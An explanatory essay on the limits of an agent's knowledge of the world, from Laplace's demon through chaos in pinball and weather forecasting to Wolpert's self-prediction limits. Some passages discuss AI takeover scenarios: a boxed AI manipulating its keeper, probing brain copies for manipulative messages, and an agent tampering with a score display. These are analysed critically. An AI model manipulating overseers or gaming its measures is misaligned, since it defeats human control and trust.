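# Whether a powerful agent could know the complete state of the world

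## What it would mean to know the state of the world

The state of the world at a given time is a full description of everything in it, at some stated level of detail, such as the position of every particle or the contents of every warehouse. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have asked whether any agent could know such a state, and what the agent could do with the knowledge. The best-known statement of the idea is in an 1814 essay by the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace, translated into English as *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902). Laplace imagines an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces of nature and the situation of every being in it, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. It could describe the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom in a single formula. Nothing would be uncertain for it, and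 "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes".

Later writers call this figure Laplace's demon. Laplace wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from it. Two pages later, he wrote that a molecule of air follows its path as surely as a planet does, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2026), in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, calls the demon a straw man. On his reading, Laplace's real subject is that ignorance, and probability is the tool for dealing with it.

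The reading is fair to the essay, but the demon has had a career of its own. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, examine the common assumption that a superintelligence, meaning an agent with arbitrarily great cognitive ability that still obeys the laws of physics, would have practically unlimited power. One of the supports they find for it is Laplace's picture. If the world is as predictable as that, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to exploit the regularity and excel at anything. (They go on to dispute this, because in chaotic systems small errors about the present grow exponentially.)

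### Laws, data and computation

In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) name the three things the demon needs. Dynamical omniscience is knowing the true law by which a system changes. Observational omniscience is knowing the system's true starting state. Computational omniscience is the ability to work out what follows from the two, for any time and arbitrarily fast. Lawrence calls these laws, data and compute.

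An agent can have some of these and lack the rest. Frigg and colleagues illustrate this with two apprentices who forecast the number of fish in a pond, expressed as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. Both compute perfectly, and both start from the same 1,024 candidate values for the present population, since neither can measure it exactly. The senior apprentice has the true law of growth. The junior has a standard textbook equation that departs from the true law by at most 0.005 in any one week. Their forecasts overlap fairly well after two weeks and after four, but hardly at all after eight, when the junior gives high probability to outcomes that do not happen. Faster computing would not fix this, because the error is in the junior's equation. That equation is chaotic, though, and so small an error might do little harm in a non-chaotic system.

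Lawrence wonders whether proving that any one of the three is out of reach would show that demon-like intelligences are impossible, and leaves the question open. According to Scientific American, the physicist David Wolpert has already proved a theorem of roughly this kind, which shows that the demon fails if it must be part of the universe it predicts.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Laplace's demon knows the present and predicts the future. People who discuss very capable agents often conflate these abilities with knowing everything, or with being able to get whatever one wants. There are four separate claims here: that an agent could know every truth, that it could know the complete present state, that it could predict the future state, and that it could know enough to achieve its ends.

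Knowing every truth is the strongest of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Omniscience* gives the usual definition, that a being is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. This includes all of mathematics and history as well as the present. It may also include truths that no description of the world could contain. The philosopher Norman Kretzmann imagined a man called Jones, in hospital with amnesia, who could read in a newspaper that Jones is in hospital without realising that the report is about him. Kretzmann argued that Jones lacks a piece of knowledge that only Jones can have.

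The philosopher Patrick Grim has argued on logical grounds that knowing every truth is impossible. If there were a set of all truths, then for any given truth and each subset of the set, there would be a further truth stating whether the given truth belongs to that subset. There would therefore be at least as many truths as subsets. But Georg Cantor proved that a set always has more subsets than members, so there can be no set of all truths. Alvin Plantinga replied that a being could know every truth without there being a set of them all. A parallel argument shows that there is no set of all propositions, yet it still makes sense to say that every proposition is either true or false. Plantinga's reply seems sufficient, but even if Grim is right, his argument does not rule out knowing the complete state of the world. Ten coins on a table can show 1,024 combinations of heads and tails, and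 a list of ten entries completely describes the one they show, however many truths there may be about sets of truths.

The second claim, about the present state, depends on how much "the world" covers. The same encyclopedia's entry *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Mary, who looks up at night, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. A complete description of the solar system a month earlier would not have settled that she would do so, because the starlight had not yet entered the solar system. An agent would need to know the state of everything within a light-month to work out what will happen here over the next month, and the state of all of space to work out the whole future. In the second case, it would also need to know that its description left nothing out.

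Knowing the present state of the world may not be enough to predict its future. Determinism is the thesis that the state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards, but it does not follow that anyone could work out what happens. The encyclopedia treats determinism and predictability by finite agents as logically unconnected. Prediction can also be possible without full knowledge of the present state. For example, one can predict that a marble dropped anywhere into a bowl will end up at the bottom without knowing where it started. Some philosophers of religion separate present from future knowledge even in God. Peter Geach held that there is no future to be known beyond present trends and tendencies, and Richard Swinburne excludes future free actions from what an omniscient being must know.

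An agent may be able to achieve its goals while knowing much less than any of this. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out in reply that people forecast the weather but also find ways to handle whatever weather comes. Two recent mathematical results quantify how much an agent must know to succeed. Both model the world as a list of states, with a choice of actions in each state and a fixed probability that a given action leads from one state to another.

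*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) starts from complete ignorance of those probabilities and calculates how much one learns from being told the best policy for a single goal. The answer is exactly n log m bits, for n states and m actions. There are mⁿ possible policies, and each is best in an equal share of the possible worlds, so learning which is best divides the possibilities by mⁿ. With three states and two actions, that is 3 bits, whereas a full description of that world takes twelve independent probabilities, each a real number.

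An agent that can pursue many goals must know more. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that one can recover the world's transition probabilities from the behaviour of an agent that succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent at any goal with a limited number of steps. The error for a transition of probability P is at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))), where n is now the greatest number of steps in a goal and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible. If an agent never falls short of the best possible on goals of up to 51 steps, the error for a transition of probability 0.5 is at most 0.1. For a transition of probability 0.001, the bound is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the agent may be very competent and still have learned nothing about rare events.

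In both proofs the agent sees the current state in full, so the proofs concern its knowledge of the laws. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the second result to agents that see only part of the state. These theorems therefore require an agent to know more as its goals become more ambitious, but they don't require a complete model at any finite level of ambition. Engineers take the same view in practice. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model can be useful without capturing every aspect of the environment.

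Refuting one of the four claims therefore does not generally refute the others. An agent might know the present state but fail to predict the future, or fail at both and still get what it wants. The one exception is that an agent that cannot know the present state cannot know every truth, since some truths are about the present.

### Knowledge as the ruling out of possibilities

So far "know" has had its everyday meaning, but the impossibility results depend on a stricter one. Laplace comes close to it in an example with three urns, one of which holds only black balls and the other two only white. Someone who knows only this gives a one-third chance that a ball drawn from the third urn will be black. The chance rises to one half once they learn that the first urn holds white balls, and they become certain once they learn the same of the second. The urns stay the same throughout, but the number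 of arrangements that fit the evidence falls from three to two to one.

The modern definition, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, keeps the list of arrangements and drops the probabilities. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation compatible with what the agent has observed. Suppose two coins lie under two cups. There are four possible situations: both heads, both tails, heads on the left only, and heads on the right only. Ann lifts the left cup and sees heads, which leaves two situations. The left coin shows heads in both, so she knows that it does and that at least one coin shows heads. She does not know the state of the table, because the right coin shows heads in one of the remaining situations and tails in the other.

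Now Ben, out of Ann's sight, lifts the right cup and sees tails, which leaves him with two possible situations as well, heads on the left only or tails on both. Neither of them knows the complete state, but only one situation is on both their lists, so anyone who had seen both coins would know it. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call this distributed knowledge, meaning what a group would know if its members pooled all their information. It can include facts that no member has observed, such as the fact that the two coins show different faces, which follows only from the two peeks together. But it cannot include everything. If there were a third coin under a cup that nobody lifted, the pooled information would still leave two possible situations.

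As Halpern and Moses point out, the definition takes no account of computing power. An agent counts as knowing whatever follows from its observations, even if it has never worked it out. It also counts as knowing the laws, because the list of possible situations excludes any that the laws forbid. In Laplace's terms, the agent can lack only data, not laws or computation. The definition is therefore a poor guide to what a real agent will have thought of, but it is useful for proving limits, because a faster processor will not help with a fact that even this idealised agent does not know.

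### Observers who depend on reports

Laplace gives the demon all its data at one instant and does not explain how the data reached it. For any agent with a location, most facts about the world concern other places, so information about them has to travel to reach it. Computer scientists study this situation in distributed systems, which consist of processes (separate computers or participants) and a network over which they send one another messages. Each process has access only to its own state and the messages it receives. In an asynchronous system, there is no upper limit on how long a message may take or how much faster one process may run than another. Processes can also fail, either through a crash fault, in which a process stops and sends nothing more, or through a Byzantine fault, in which it departs from its instructions in any way, including by sending contradictory reports to different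 processes.

This vocabulary comes from computer networks, but it also fits a government that reads dispatches from its embassies, or a robot that relies on cameras in other rooms. Each camera or embassy is a process, and each report is a message. A dead camera has a crash fault, and a bribed ambassador has a Byzantine fault. Mary's starlight is also a message, and it shows the star as it was years earlier. However many sensors an agent has, it learns about distant places late, and only if the sensor and the channel have worked. If everything does work, pooling the reports can give the agent the distributed knowledge of all its sources. Some kinds of group knowledge require more than pooling, especially common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

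### The case for expecting more knowledge

None of this shows that present human knowledge is near its limit, and the historical record suggests the opposite. Laplace's own example is a comet that spread terror through Europe in 1456, when people took comets for signs of divine anger. Edmond Halley later recognised it as the comet of 1531, 1607 and 1682, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and put its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace reports that observation confirmed this forecast. It required all three things the demon needs: two centuries of recorded sightings, the law of gravity, and what Laplace calls "immense calculations".

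Heninger and Johnson argue for limits, but they grant that large simulations of the atmosphere have become steadily better at forecasting the next few days. They also give two reasons to expect machines to go well beyond people. It would be a suspicious coincidence if human intelligence were close to the maximum, and AI systems already outperform humans at some tasks. The second reason has become stronger since 2023. They argue that particular tasks have low ceilings, and accept that many others leave ample room above human ability.

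Another reader of their essay objected to discussing the two matters together. The reader imagines an AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually able and conscientious people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies around the world. This AI would be far more capable than humanity is now, even though it would not be omniscient.

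## Pinball and the weather: prediction from imperfect measurements

Small errors in an agent's measurements of the present will make its predictions slightly wrong in some systems and completely wrong in others, depending on how fast the errors grow. In a 2023 post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, Jeffrey Heninger worked this out for a simplified game of pinball. The player knows the laws of motion exactly and can compute anything, and lacks only perfect data.

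### Twelve bounces

The table is flat and frictionless. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand at the corners of a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them, and the ball bounces off them without losing speed. The player wants to keep it bouncing among the three for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball heads for a disk along a line that passes the centre at a distance b. It hits the rim where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with b = R sin θ, and leaves at an angle of 2θ to the line it came in on. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side, meets the surface at an angle that differs by dθ = db / (R cos θ), so it leaves in a direction that differs by 2dθ. By the time they reach the next disk, at least L away, the two balls are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is at most 1, this distance is at least (2L/R) db, which is 5 db, so the gap between the two paths grows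 at least fivefold with every bounce.

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ m across. Twelve bounces multiply an error of that size by 5¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁸, which makes it about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the next disk in the centre may miss it.

| Bounces | Size of an error that began as the width of an atom |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 nanometres |
| 4 | 63 nanometres |
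| 8 | 0.04 millimetres |
| 10 | 1 millimetre |
| 11 | 5 millimetres |
| 12 | 2.4 centimetres |

The forecast is still accurate to a millimetre after ten bounces but useless after twelve. If anything, Heninger's calculation overstates how long the forecast stays accurate, because it leaves out any error in the ball's initial velocity, and off-centre hits spread the paths by more than a factor of five.

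More generally, if an initial error ε grows by a factor k at each step, it reaches the largest tolerable error Δ after N = ln(Δ/ε) / ln k steps. For a system that changes continuously, the prediction horizon is T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which errors grow. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time an error takes to grow about 2.7-fold.

Reducing the initial uncertainty brings only logarithmic returns, as Heninger and Johnson put it in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, and can tolerate an error of 2 cm, can predict 3.3 bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, extends this to 11.9 bounces. A further million-fold improvement would add 8.6 more. To predict 24 bounces, the player would have to place the ball to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ m, less than a thousandth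 of the width of a proton.

### Why the initial error cannot be zero

If precision could improve without limit, even logarithmic returns would allow prediction arbitrarily far ahead, but Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents this. The uncertainty in an object's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum is always at least ħ/2, where ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. This limit applies to the state of the object itself, so a better instrument can't overcome it. If a player fixes the ball's position more precisely, its velocity becomes less certain, which makes its position less certain by the time it reaches the next disk. Even the best compromise between the two leaves some error, which the bounces amplify like any other error.

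Heninger takes the diameter of an atom as the smallest possible measurement error, citing the uncertainty principle. This is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. Fixing the position of an 80-gram ball to within 10⁻¹⁰ m makes its velocity uncertain by only about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second, which is negligible. At a speed of one metre per second, the best compromise between precision in position and in velocity leaves an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ m at the first disk, and the fivefold rule then gives about 22 bounces. An atom's width is still a sensible limit on precision for a real table, because the surfaces of the ball and the disks are made of atoms that heat keeps moving. The prediction limit is therefore about 12 bounces in practice and about 22 in principle.

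Using quantum mechanics for the whole calculation would not help. Quantum mechanics represents the ball as a wave, and Heninger argues that the wave spreads at the same rate as the classical error. Once the wave covers the table, the theory gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

### From prediction to skill

Heninger concludes that no intelligence can predict the ball's path among the disks for more than 12 bounces. A superintelligence with better cameras and machining might beat people at predicting eight bounces, which by the same calculation requires a launch accurate to about 50 nanometres, but the 12-bounce limit would still apply. Heninger and Johnson conclude more generally that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns when a system is chaotic.

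AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the idea to stories about very powerful AI. In one, an AI locked in a box says something to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. No intelligence could foresee the whole chain, since parts of it would pass through chaotic systems. A similar argument applies to brains. Chaos in neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second, so even an excellent copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original wherever the brain is chaotic. An AI could not then find the perfect manipulative message by testing candidates on the copy. This argument is weaker than the one about pinball, because nobody knows how much of human behaviour depends on the chaotic parts. AI Impacts grants that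 people are clearly predictable some of the time.

Readers of the posts mostly accepted the arithmetic but rejected the conclusion Heninger drew from it. They disputed Heninger's claim that if you cannot predict what will happen, "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you ...". But the post describes a strategy that does work consistently. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, keeping it away from the disks as much as they can. One critic said that the best players can keep a ball in play for days and stop only because of fatigue. Heninger treats this style of play as further evidence that chaos limits skill, since experts have to avoid the chaos. The critics' argument is stronger, because being unable to predict the ball's path beyond 12 bounces among the disks does not limit the score. They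 also pointed out that an agent that needed a high score could move the ball with a magnet, or open the machine and change the number on the display.

Forecasters can also predict the statistics of a chaotic system without predicting its path. Nobody can say which disk a particular ball will hit on its twentieth bounce, but it is easy to estimate what fraction of balls will last that long. Similarly, a forecaster who cannot predict the weather on a given day next July can be confident that July in Europe will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems, but add that in some systems the statistics drift unpredictably, and in others they depend on how the system started.

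Another objection is that the argument would apply to people as well. It says that no agent can plan very far, because planning requires prediction and chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, yet people have travelled to the Moon. To show that chaos will hold back a superintelligence in particular, one would have to show that humans have already found most of the exploitable regularities, which Heninger and Johnson do not claim. AI Impacts even thinks it unlikely that people with the help of narrow AI systems could compete effectively with a superintelligence, since many things that people do badly do not seem inherently unpredictable. The objection does not rule out the more modest claim that no agent can make certain specific predictions.

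### Steering a chaotic system

A player who pushes a pinball once and then looks away can control it no further ahead than they can predict it. Some readers argued that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer, because small pushes have large effects. On the pinball table, shifting the ball sideways by the width of an atom changes its position 12 bounces later by more than 2 cm, so in principle a very weak push could send it to whichever disk the player chooses. But to know which way to push, the player has to know where the ball would otherwise have gone, which requires knowing its present position to better than the width of an atom.

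Repeated measurement and correction can keep the error small. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within 0.1 mm before every bounce, and a magnet corrects its path. The remaining error grows to 0.5 mm by the next bounce, when the camera measures again and the magnet removes most of it. If the magnet is accurate enough, the error never gets much larger than 0.5 mm, and the ball can stay among the disks indefinitely. With the same camera, a passive observer could predict only about three bounces ahead. Correcting every third bounce would be just enough, since the error grows from 0.1 mm to 12.5 mm in three bounces, but correcting every fourth would not, since the error would reach 62.5 mm. Each bounce makes the range of possible positions five times as wide, so the player needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of new information per bounce to keep the error from growing.

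The readers are therefore right that an agent can control a system whose distant future it cannot predict, but the agent has to keep watching the system and intervening. In the pinball example, losing the camera for four bounces means losing the ball. AI Impacts makes the same point about the weather, which people can already influence a little by seeding clouds. Anyone who wanted to control it would have to adjust their inputs every day as the errors grew. The plan that starts with a change in someone's tone of voice also fails for this reason, unless the AI can keep watching and intervening. Other agents may also notice what is happening and push back faster than the AI can respond.

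Constant action can sometimes replace knowledge of a system's state. For example, a rigid pendulum will stand upright above its pivot without any sensor if the pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, though it will fall once the vibration stops. This is a limited example, because an upside-down pendulum is unstable but not chaotic.

### Estimating the state of the atmosphere

Heninger's pinball table is an idealisation, and nobody has measured how far ahead anyone can predict the ball's path. Weather forecasters, however, have been comparing their predictions with outcomes for decades.

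A weather forecast has to start from a description of the whole atmosphere, but no instrument supplies one. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure some quantities in some places, all with errors, and leave large gaps. Forecasters fill the gaps by data assimilation, which combines the new observations with an earlier forecast for the same moment. Suppose the earlier forecast gives 10 °C for a town, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 12 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate is an average that weights each figure by one over the square of its typical error. This gives 11.6 °C, with a typical error of 0.9 degrees, which is smaller than that of either source alone.

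Doing this for the whole globe can also correct the estimate in places with no instruments. In a method called four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var, a computer searches for the starting state whose forecast best fits all the observations made over several hours, without straying too far from the earlier forecast. If a balloon measures a stronger wind than expected, the pressure some distance upwind must have been different a few hours before, so the method changes the estimate there.

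Meteorologists call the result an analysis. A reanalysis applies one such method to decades of past observations. The best-known is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and most machine-learned weather models train on it. An analysis always leaves some uncertainty. ECMWF varies the observations and the model slightly to produce 50 alternative analyses. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig use some of these to represent uncertainty about the present state of the atmosphere. The 50 analyses are a small sample of the possible states consistent with the evidence.

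### Lorenz's finite horizon

On the pinball table, every fivefold improvement in precision lets us predict one more bounce, and only quantum mechanics limits how far this can go. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurements help less with the atmosphere. Air moves in eddies of many sizes, and the small ones change faster than the large ones. An error in the smallest eddies soon makes them completely unpredictable. It then spreads to eddies twice the size, which takes somewhat longer, and eventually to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. Measuring eddies half as large as before extends the forecast only by the time the error takes to spread one more step, and the steps get shorter as the eddies get smaller.

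In the standard theory of turbulence, each step takes about 0.63 times as long as the next one up. If the top step took five days, to pick an illustrative figure, the steps would last 5, 3.1, 2.0, 1.25 days and so on, and the infinite series would add up to 13.5 days. Measuring ever smaller eddies would extend the forecast toward 13.5 days but never past it. Selz and Craig use "butterfly effect" only for this finite limit, not for the ordinary sensitivity of a system like the pinball table.

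Lorenz estimated the limit at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 report in which Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. They add that Lorenz's 1969 model lacked dissipation and other processes that matter in real weather, as he later acknowledged. Studies with more realistic models have put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

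Selz and Craig describe how errors spread in these models. Tiny errors grow fastest where moist air rises and forms clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours the pattern of clouds is no longer predictable. Waves in the air then carry the errors outwards, and after about two weeks they have reached even the largest weather patterns.

Actual forecasts do not yet get this far. Forecasters usually score them by the correlation between predicted and observed departures from normal conditions for the time of year. By convention, a forecast is useful if this correlation is at least 0.6. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a common type of machine-learning model whose forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stay above this level for 9.1 days.

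These forecasts fail because today's analyses contain errors large enough to grow directly at the scale of whole weather systems, not because of the butterfly effect. According to Selz and Craig, the butterfly effect would begin to dominate only if those errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. One study that Vonich and Hakim cite estimates that such a reduction would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. If that is right, an agent with much better instruments could forecast perhaps five days further ahead than present forecasters, and further improvements would help very little.

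### Thirty days, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim set out to challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a machine-learned model from Google DeepMind, which takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and computes the state six hours later. Feeding each result back into the model extends the forecast. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could efficiently calculate how a forecast's error would change with each of the millions of numbers in the starting state.

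Vonich and Hakim chose 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. For each, they ran a forecast from ERA5, compared it with ERA5's record of the following days, and changed the starting state slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first for two days of weather and then for gradually longer periods, up to 14 days. For 61 starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and continued to 32 days.

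The new starting states reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In the 61 longer runs, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and had some statistically detectable skill until day 33. The changes to the starting states were no larger than typical errors in analyses, and some of them make physical sense. On average, the changes strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak.

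None of these runs was an ordinary forecast, because Vonich and Hakim chose each starting state using the weather it was supposed to predict. Someone who films a pinball through 12 bounces can likewise work out where it started to within about the width of an atom. Each bounce magnifies any difference in starting position fivefold, so the later path reveals where the ball began, but by then the 12 bounces are over. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no way to find such starting states in real time. They also tried adding the average of all the changes to every starting state, which is the kind of correction a forecaster could make in advance, but it reduced the error by only 1–2%.

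The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month from some starting states close to the official ones. Vonich and Hakim think the natural explanation is that the atmosphere itself is predictable for at least that long at large scales. Another possible explanation follows from the argument about steering. Small changes to the starting state of a chaotic model have large effects later, so anyone who knows the target can use them to guide the model towards it. The procedure may have matched the actual weather partly by finding starting states that cancelled out GraphCast's own errors.

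To check for this, Vonich and Hakim gave the new starting states to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learned model with a different design. The new states reduced its error at four days by 21% on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast. This improvement suggests that the changes corrected some real errors in ERA5, but the smaller reduction suggests that much of the benefit was specific to GraphCast. The comparison was somewhat unfair, though, because Pangu-Weather starts from one moment instead of two and so could use only half of the adjusted data.

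### Whether learned models contain the butterfly effect

If small errors grow more slowly in GraphCast than in the real atmosphere, a long forecast horizon in GraphCast is weak evidence that the atmosphere can be predicted that far ahead. Selz and Craig tested how such errors grow in GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and four other AI models in 2026. They started each model from five states that differed by only a thousandth of today's uncertainty, and compared the results with those of ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of physics.

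In ICON, the tiny differences grew very quickly around storms and then spread, as expected. None of the AI models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. In some of them, small errors grew no faster than large ones, which would mean that better measurements could extend the forecast without limit. Others did show rapid growth, but it came from numerical noise, and for some models it depended on whether the computer used a graphics processor or an ordinary one. The size and design of the models made little difference, so Selz and Craig suspect the training data is the problem.

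*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one. In all four, errors moved to larger scales over time, as they should, but the paper concludes that the models struggle to reproduce how rapidly errors grow at the start. The evidence for this is limited because, at a scale of about 400 km, three of the models began with errors that were already as large as they could get, leaving no growth to observe. Only the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, which combines a physical model with a neural network, started with much smaller errors, and these did not grow as expected.

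Hassanzadeh and colleagues have the best explanation so far. They used Lorenz's simple stand-in for the atmosphere, a set of equations with 8 slow variables for the large scales and 256 fast ones for the small scales. They trained 12 networks of the same design on different selections of data from these equations. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step showed explosive error growth much like that of the true equations, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

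The same trade-off appears in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one on its own, the 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour network, small errors grew rapidly, and forecasts were useful for only 2 days. They call this growth "butterfly-like" because even hourly ERA5 data leave out most of the small scales. Their explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small eddies on large ones, but not how errors in the small eddies spread.

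Knowing more about the atmosphere does not in itself make prediction harder, because an ideal forecaster could ignore data that did not help. But a network that has to predict the small scales as well as the large ones makes errors in both, and the small-scale errors make its large-scale predictions worse.

Coarse data also allowed Hassanzadeh and colleagues to train a network that works backwards from today's weather and usefully reconstructs the weather up to 6.5 days earlier. Laplace's demon could see the past as easily as the future, but running the physical equations backwards for a system with friction soon fails because small errors grow rapidly.

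Other work also suggests that these models succeed partly by suppressing small-scale detail. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI models for a simulated year each. The stable ones removed noise that the researchers added to their inputs, while the unstable ones amplified fine detail. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, found that different AI models represent the atmosphere in similar ways, and ask whether the models might be solving physical equations that differ from the conventional ones.

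Vonich and Hakim know that small errors don't grow rapidly in GraphCast, and they suggest that this may not be a fault. Their runs stayed close to the real weather for weeks, so errors in small eddies may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. The ICON simulations suggest the opposite, but ICON is a model too, and nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one tiny change.

### Wrong data or wrong laws

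Vonich and Hakim became less confident of their earlier interpretation in a November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. This time they left the starting state alone and made small corrections to GraphCast, again with hindsight. Over ten days and 36 starting times, this reduced the forecast error by 76%, compared with 79% for changing only the starting state and 80% for changing both. Frigg and colleagues' junior apprentice went wrong only because of a slightly false law. In real forecasting, nobody knows in advance whether the data or the law is at fault, and these results show that correcting one can make up for errors in the other.

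Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather as a check. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise corrected GraphCast itself. With this check, the new starting states alone improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31%, down from 79% without it. For Pangu-Weather, the improvement rose from 14% to 21%. Much of GraphCast's original gain therefore seems to have come from compensating for its errors. Even the changes that help both models may not correct the data, since the models could share errors.

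When Vonich and Hakim allowed a separate correction to GraphCast for each day of the forecast, the error fell by 87%. A flexible enough procedure can fit past weather very closely even if it has found nothing true about the atmosphere, and they say they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins. They are now unsure whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit on prediction. They propose testing the new starting states against independent observations and in more models. In their earlier paper, they also suggested trying them in a conventional physics-based model, where small errors would grow as quickly as they must for Lorenz's argument to hold.

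## A perfect predictor that is part of the world it predicts

Laplace's demon makes none of the errors in data or laws that cause forecasts of pinball and the weather to fail, but Laplace did not say where the demon is. If it were outside the universe, it could watch without affecting anything. If it were inside, its memory and answers would be physical, so a complete account of the world would have to include them. Wolpert proved in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) that for any predictor inside the universe, there is a yes-or-no question it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly, even with exact data and unlimited computing power.

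### Inference devices

Wolpert starts with the set U of all histories that the laws of physics allow. Each history u, which he calls a worldline, is one course of events across all of space and time. Any fact about the universe is a function of u. For example, the temperature in Paris at noon tomorrow is a function Γ that gives a number for each history.

Wolpert treats observation, prediction and memory alike. In each, someone sets up an apparatus, and the apparatus or its user eventually gives an answer. He therefore defines an inference device as a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, including its program, its data and the question its user has chosen. The conclusion function Y gives the device's answer, yes or no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. Since the device is part of the universe, each history fixes the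 values of both X and Y.

Wolpert splits larger questions into yes-or-no questions called probes. A probe of Γ asks whether Γ has one particular value, such as 20 °C. A device weakly infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, it has some setup x that guarantees a correct answer:

in every history u with X(u) = x, Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

This is a modest requirement. The device need not understand the question, and the answer may even come after the event.

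Imagine a camera that points at a lamp. Its operator can set it to report whether the lamp is on, or to report whether the lamp is off. This tiny universe has four histories:

| Lamp | Question the operator sets | Camera's answer | True answer to "Is the camera's answer no?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | Is it on? | yes | no |
| on | Is it off? | no | yes |
| off | Is it on? | no | yes |
| off | Is it off? | yes | no |

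With either setting, the camera is right whether the lamp is on or off, so it infers the state of the lamp.

### A question that every device gets wrong

Suppose any device is asked whether its own conclusion is "no". The true answer is "yes" in every history where the device concludes "no", and "no" in every history where it concludes "yes". The device is therefore wrong in every history, however it is set up, and the last two columns of the table differ in every row. So every device has a question that it cannot answer correctly. In a later restatement, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) calls some of these proofs "almost trivial" and describes them as extensions of the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars.

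The question need not mention the device. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe displays its answer at time t. Let G be the set of all possible states of the universe at t in which the display reads "yes". Under the laws, each state in G leads to a state at some later time t′. Let H be the set of these later states. The operator asks the computer whether the universe's state at t′ will be outside H.

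If the computer displays "yes", the universe is in G at time t, so it will be in H at t′ and the answer is wrong. If the computer displays "no", the universe is outside G, so it will be outside H and the answer is also wrong. This second step assumes that two different states never lead to the same later state, which is true in classical mechanics. The question is only about how matter will be arranged at t′, perhaps a century later. The computer would fail however long the program ran, and even if its memory already contained the right answer, because displaying that answer would make it wrong.

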